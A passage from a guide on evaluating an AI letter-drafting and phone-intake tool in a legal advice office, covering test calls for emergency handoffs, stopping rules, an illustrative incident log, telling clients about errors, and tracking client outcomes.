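A small pilot can't prove that a tool is safe. An office that sends 60 letters in three months and finds no serious error has shown only that the rate of serious errors is probably below 5%. That may be a good reason to continue with full review, but not to stop reading the letters. Small offices could pool their results if they use the same version of the tool and the same protocol. A much smaller sample can give an office enough reason to pause, for example if two of the first 20 letters contain a serious error.

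### Testing escalation at both ends

The office's tool talks to tenants before it drafts anything, so it also has to recognise those who need a lawyer that day. Staff who answer the phones should write the test calls, because the paralegals on the Stanford housing hotline found faults that tests with invented callers had missed. Many of the calls should be vague. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports that 70% of over 3,800 queries to a legal tool based on GPT-4 contained no facts about the person's situation.

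The office makes 100 test calls, 30 of them emergencies. The AI hands over all 30, but by the rule of three, its true rate of missed handoffs could still be as high as 10%. It also hands over 14 of the 70 ordinary calls, or 20%. These needless handoffs can overload the staff, even if they look harmless in the test.

On a normal day, the office gets 50 calls, of which four are emergencies. The AI hands the duty lawyer those four and about nine of the other 46. At 20 minutes each, 13 calls take four hours and 20 minutes, but the lawyer has three hours, enough for nine calls. The four callers left over may include an emergency. If the developers halve the rate of needless handoffs, the lawyer gets about nine calls and can answer them all. However, a change that makes the AI hand over fewer calls may also make it miss emergencies, so the office has to repeat all 100 test calls after each such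 change.

Response time should run from the moment the caller mentions the danger to the moment a qualified person speaks to her, even if the system records the handoff as complete earlier. The office should look at the slowest responses as well as the median. If staff answer most of the 30 emergency calls within six minutes but two calls late on a Friday wait until Monday, the median is still no more than six minutes. A test caller who reaches a lawyer should identify herself at once so that she doesn't keep a real caller waiting.

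Test calls can't include every kind of emergency, so during the pilot someone should also read a random sample of transcripts from real calls that the AI did not hand over, ideally on the day of the call.

### Stopping rules and the decision at the end

Voisey and colleagues advise teams to agree on their decision criteria before testing begins, so that early good news doesn't outweigh later bad news. The office could use rules like these:

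| Event (illustration) | What the office does |
|---|---|
| A serious error reaches a client, a court or the other side | Stops sending AI-drafted letters that day and checks earlier letters for the same fault |
| The AI misses an emergency, in a test or a real call | Has staff take all calls until the repaired tool passes every test call |
| Reviewers catch fewer than 30 of 40 seeded errors | Has two lawyers read every draft until a new test gives a better result |
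| More than one in ten urgent handoffs takes over an hour | Sends fewer calls to the AI or puts a second lawyer on duty |
| Client information goes to someone who should not have it | Turns the tool off and tells the client |
| The supplier changes the model | Returns to the shadow run |

The office has to define a serious error in advance, for example as one that could endanger a client or cause her to lose her home or miss a legal deadline. Any member of staff should be able to pause the tool, but only someone whose job doesn't depend on the pilot's success should be able to restart it.

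A high catch rate at the end of the pilot shows that review is useful, so it is not a reason to relax it. If the office sent 500 of its next 1,000 letters without review, about 50 harmful errors would go out in those letters, plus seven or eight in the 500 that lawyers still read. Before it stops reviewing letters, the office needs evidence about the quality of the drafts themselves.

It could decide as follows:

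| Decision | Condition (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Stop | More harmful errors reach clients than under the old service, or checking a draft takes as long as writing a letter |
| Continue with full review | Fewer errors seem to reach clients and staff save time, but the evidence is still uncertain |
| Relax review for one type of letter | 300 independent checks of that type found no serious error, and the letter contains no deadline, legal argument or refusal of help |

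Verifying AI-written documents can cancel out the time saved in drafting them. Sargeant describes a 2025 study by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird in which this happened with witness statements.

In this example, the office should continue with full review. It expects 15 escaped errors in 1,000 letters, or 24 after the correction for types, and its old service had about 30. But the old figure comes from only six errors in 200 letters, so the true number could be as low as 14 in 1,000. i.AI suggests a non-inferiority test, a test of whether a new tool is at most slightly worse than the existing process. To have an 80% chance of showing that AI-drafted letters add no more than one percentage point to a 3% error rate, the office would need about 3,600 letters from each process, which is more than most offices could manage.

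Reviewers missed four of the ten omissions, so the office could work on those next. It could change the review screen so that the client's requests appear beside the draft, then test reviewers with a new set of seeded errors. Sargeant describes an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which 24 Chinese lawyers reviewed contracts more accurately when the tool displayed its confidence level and compared the contract with a template. The same features might not help with letters, but the office could test them in the same way.

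### An incident log and a call to the client

An incident log records each harmful error that escapes and each near miss that staff catch by luck. The office should start it on the first day, and use file numbers instead of names. This is what an entry might look like:

| Field | Entry (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Found | 9 June, by a caseworker when the client phoned |
| Error | Our letter of 4 June gives 24 June as the last day to return a court form; the correct date is 14 June |
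| Source | Version 3 of the tool took the date from the wrong page |
| Review | A lawyer approved the letter after two minutes without opening the court papers |
| Client | A supervisor phoned her on 9 June, and staff filed the form with her on 10 June |
| Other clients | Staff checked 62 letters from version 3 and found the same fault in two |
| Change | The reviewer must now type in the deadline from the court papers before she sees the draft |
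| Closed | 16 June, by the supervising lawyer |

The entry on other clients helped two more people here, though it is easy to skip once the first client is safe. The entry on review should describe what happened without blaming anyone, or staff will stop reporting their own mistakes.

Lawyers often have a duty to tell the client too. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 481 (2018) requires lawyers to tell a current client about a material error, and paragraph 7.11 of the English solicitors' code requires solicitors to be open with clients when things go wrong. An advice charity outside these rules could adopt the same standard.

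The office should decide before the pilot who makes the call. A supervising lawyer seems best, because she can answer questions and can start repairing the damage during the conversation. She uses a number that the client has said is safe, with an interpreter if necessary, and might say:

> Our letter gave you the wrong date. The court needs your form by 14 June, not 24 June. We made this mistake, and we can complete the form with you now.

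She then confirms this in writing and explains how the client can complain and get independent advice about the error. If nobody answers, she tries the other contacts the client has approved and considers what the office can do in the meantime to protect the deadline. The log should record every attempt. The office should ask for a second safe contact at intake, while the client is on the phone.

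### Following what happens to clients

An office can run all these tests well and still not know whether its letters help anyone. Sargeant found no study of how AI-assisted processes in UK justice settings affected the people whose matters went through them. Evaluators had mostly asked staff whether the tools saved them time and whether they liked the results. i.AI's six standard measures are time saved, quality, users' satisfaction, running costs, usage and potential reach. None of the six covers what happened to the client, though i.AI says it may add other measures.

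Time savings don't necessarily benefit clients either. Sargeant warns that managers may respond to them by raising caseloads, so the office should record what staff did with the hours they saved. It could follow clients like this:

| When (illustration) | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Two weeks after the letter | Whether the client knew what to do next, and did it in time |
| Two months | Whether she got the repair, payment or extra time she asked for |
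| Six months | Whether she is still in her home, and whether the landlord has taken new action against her |
| Two months after a call with no letter | Whether the caller found help elsewhere |

Some of these results will arrive after the pilot ends. Voisey and colleagues suggest testing early signs of change when outcomes take months, so the two-week call is particularly useful.

The caller should ask the client what she thought of the letter and what she did after reading it. In an online experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, participants chose a savings account for an invented customer with help from ordinary written guidance or a simulated chatbot with pre-written AI answers. Those with only the chatbot chose the right account less often, yet people in the chatbot groups were more likely to say they would use a chatbot for financial decisions. Their answers to comprehension questions were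 almost as good as everyone else's, so even a client who can explain her letter correctly may do the wrong thing.

Complaints and appeals are also weak evidence. In another of HM Treasury's invented examples, officers who use AI to detect fraud reject 10% of 20,000 grant applications, while officers without it reject 5% of about the same number. The same share of rejections is overturned on appeal in both groups, and HM Treasury treats this as a sign that the AI did not lead officers to reject more legitimate applications. But the officers with AI rejected twice as many applicants, so twice as many appeals succeeded. If 4% of rejections were overturned, the officers with AI wrongly rejected at least 80 applicants and the others at least 40. An office with an AI intake tool should count wrongful refusals as a share of everyone who called.

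The office needs a comparison group to find out whether the AI made a difference. HM Treasury suggests randomly choosing who gets access to a tool first. The office could randomly assign suitable cases to receive either an AI-drafted letter or a staff-drafted one, as long as neither group waits longer for urgent help. It would have to make sure that staff keep to the assignment. i.AI reports that people in its control groups have borrowed colleagues' laptops to use the tool it was testing.

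The office should also compare results between groups of clients, such as those who speak different languages or have a disability. If 80 of its 1,000 clients speak Spanish, a random follow-up of 200 clients would include only about 16 Spanish speakers. HM Treasury recommends including more people from small groups and adjusting the overall average afterwards.

The clients who are hardest to reach may have had the worst outcomes. Suppose the office tries to phone 200 clients after six months and reaches 120, of whom 108, or 90%, are still in their homes. If half of the other 80 have lost their homes, the true figure is 148 out of 200, or 74%. Staff could check public court records for the missing clients where the law and the clients' consent allow it, and should report the number they couldn't trace beside the result.
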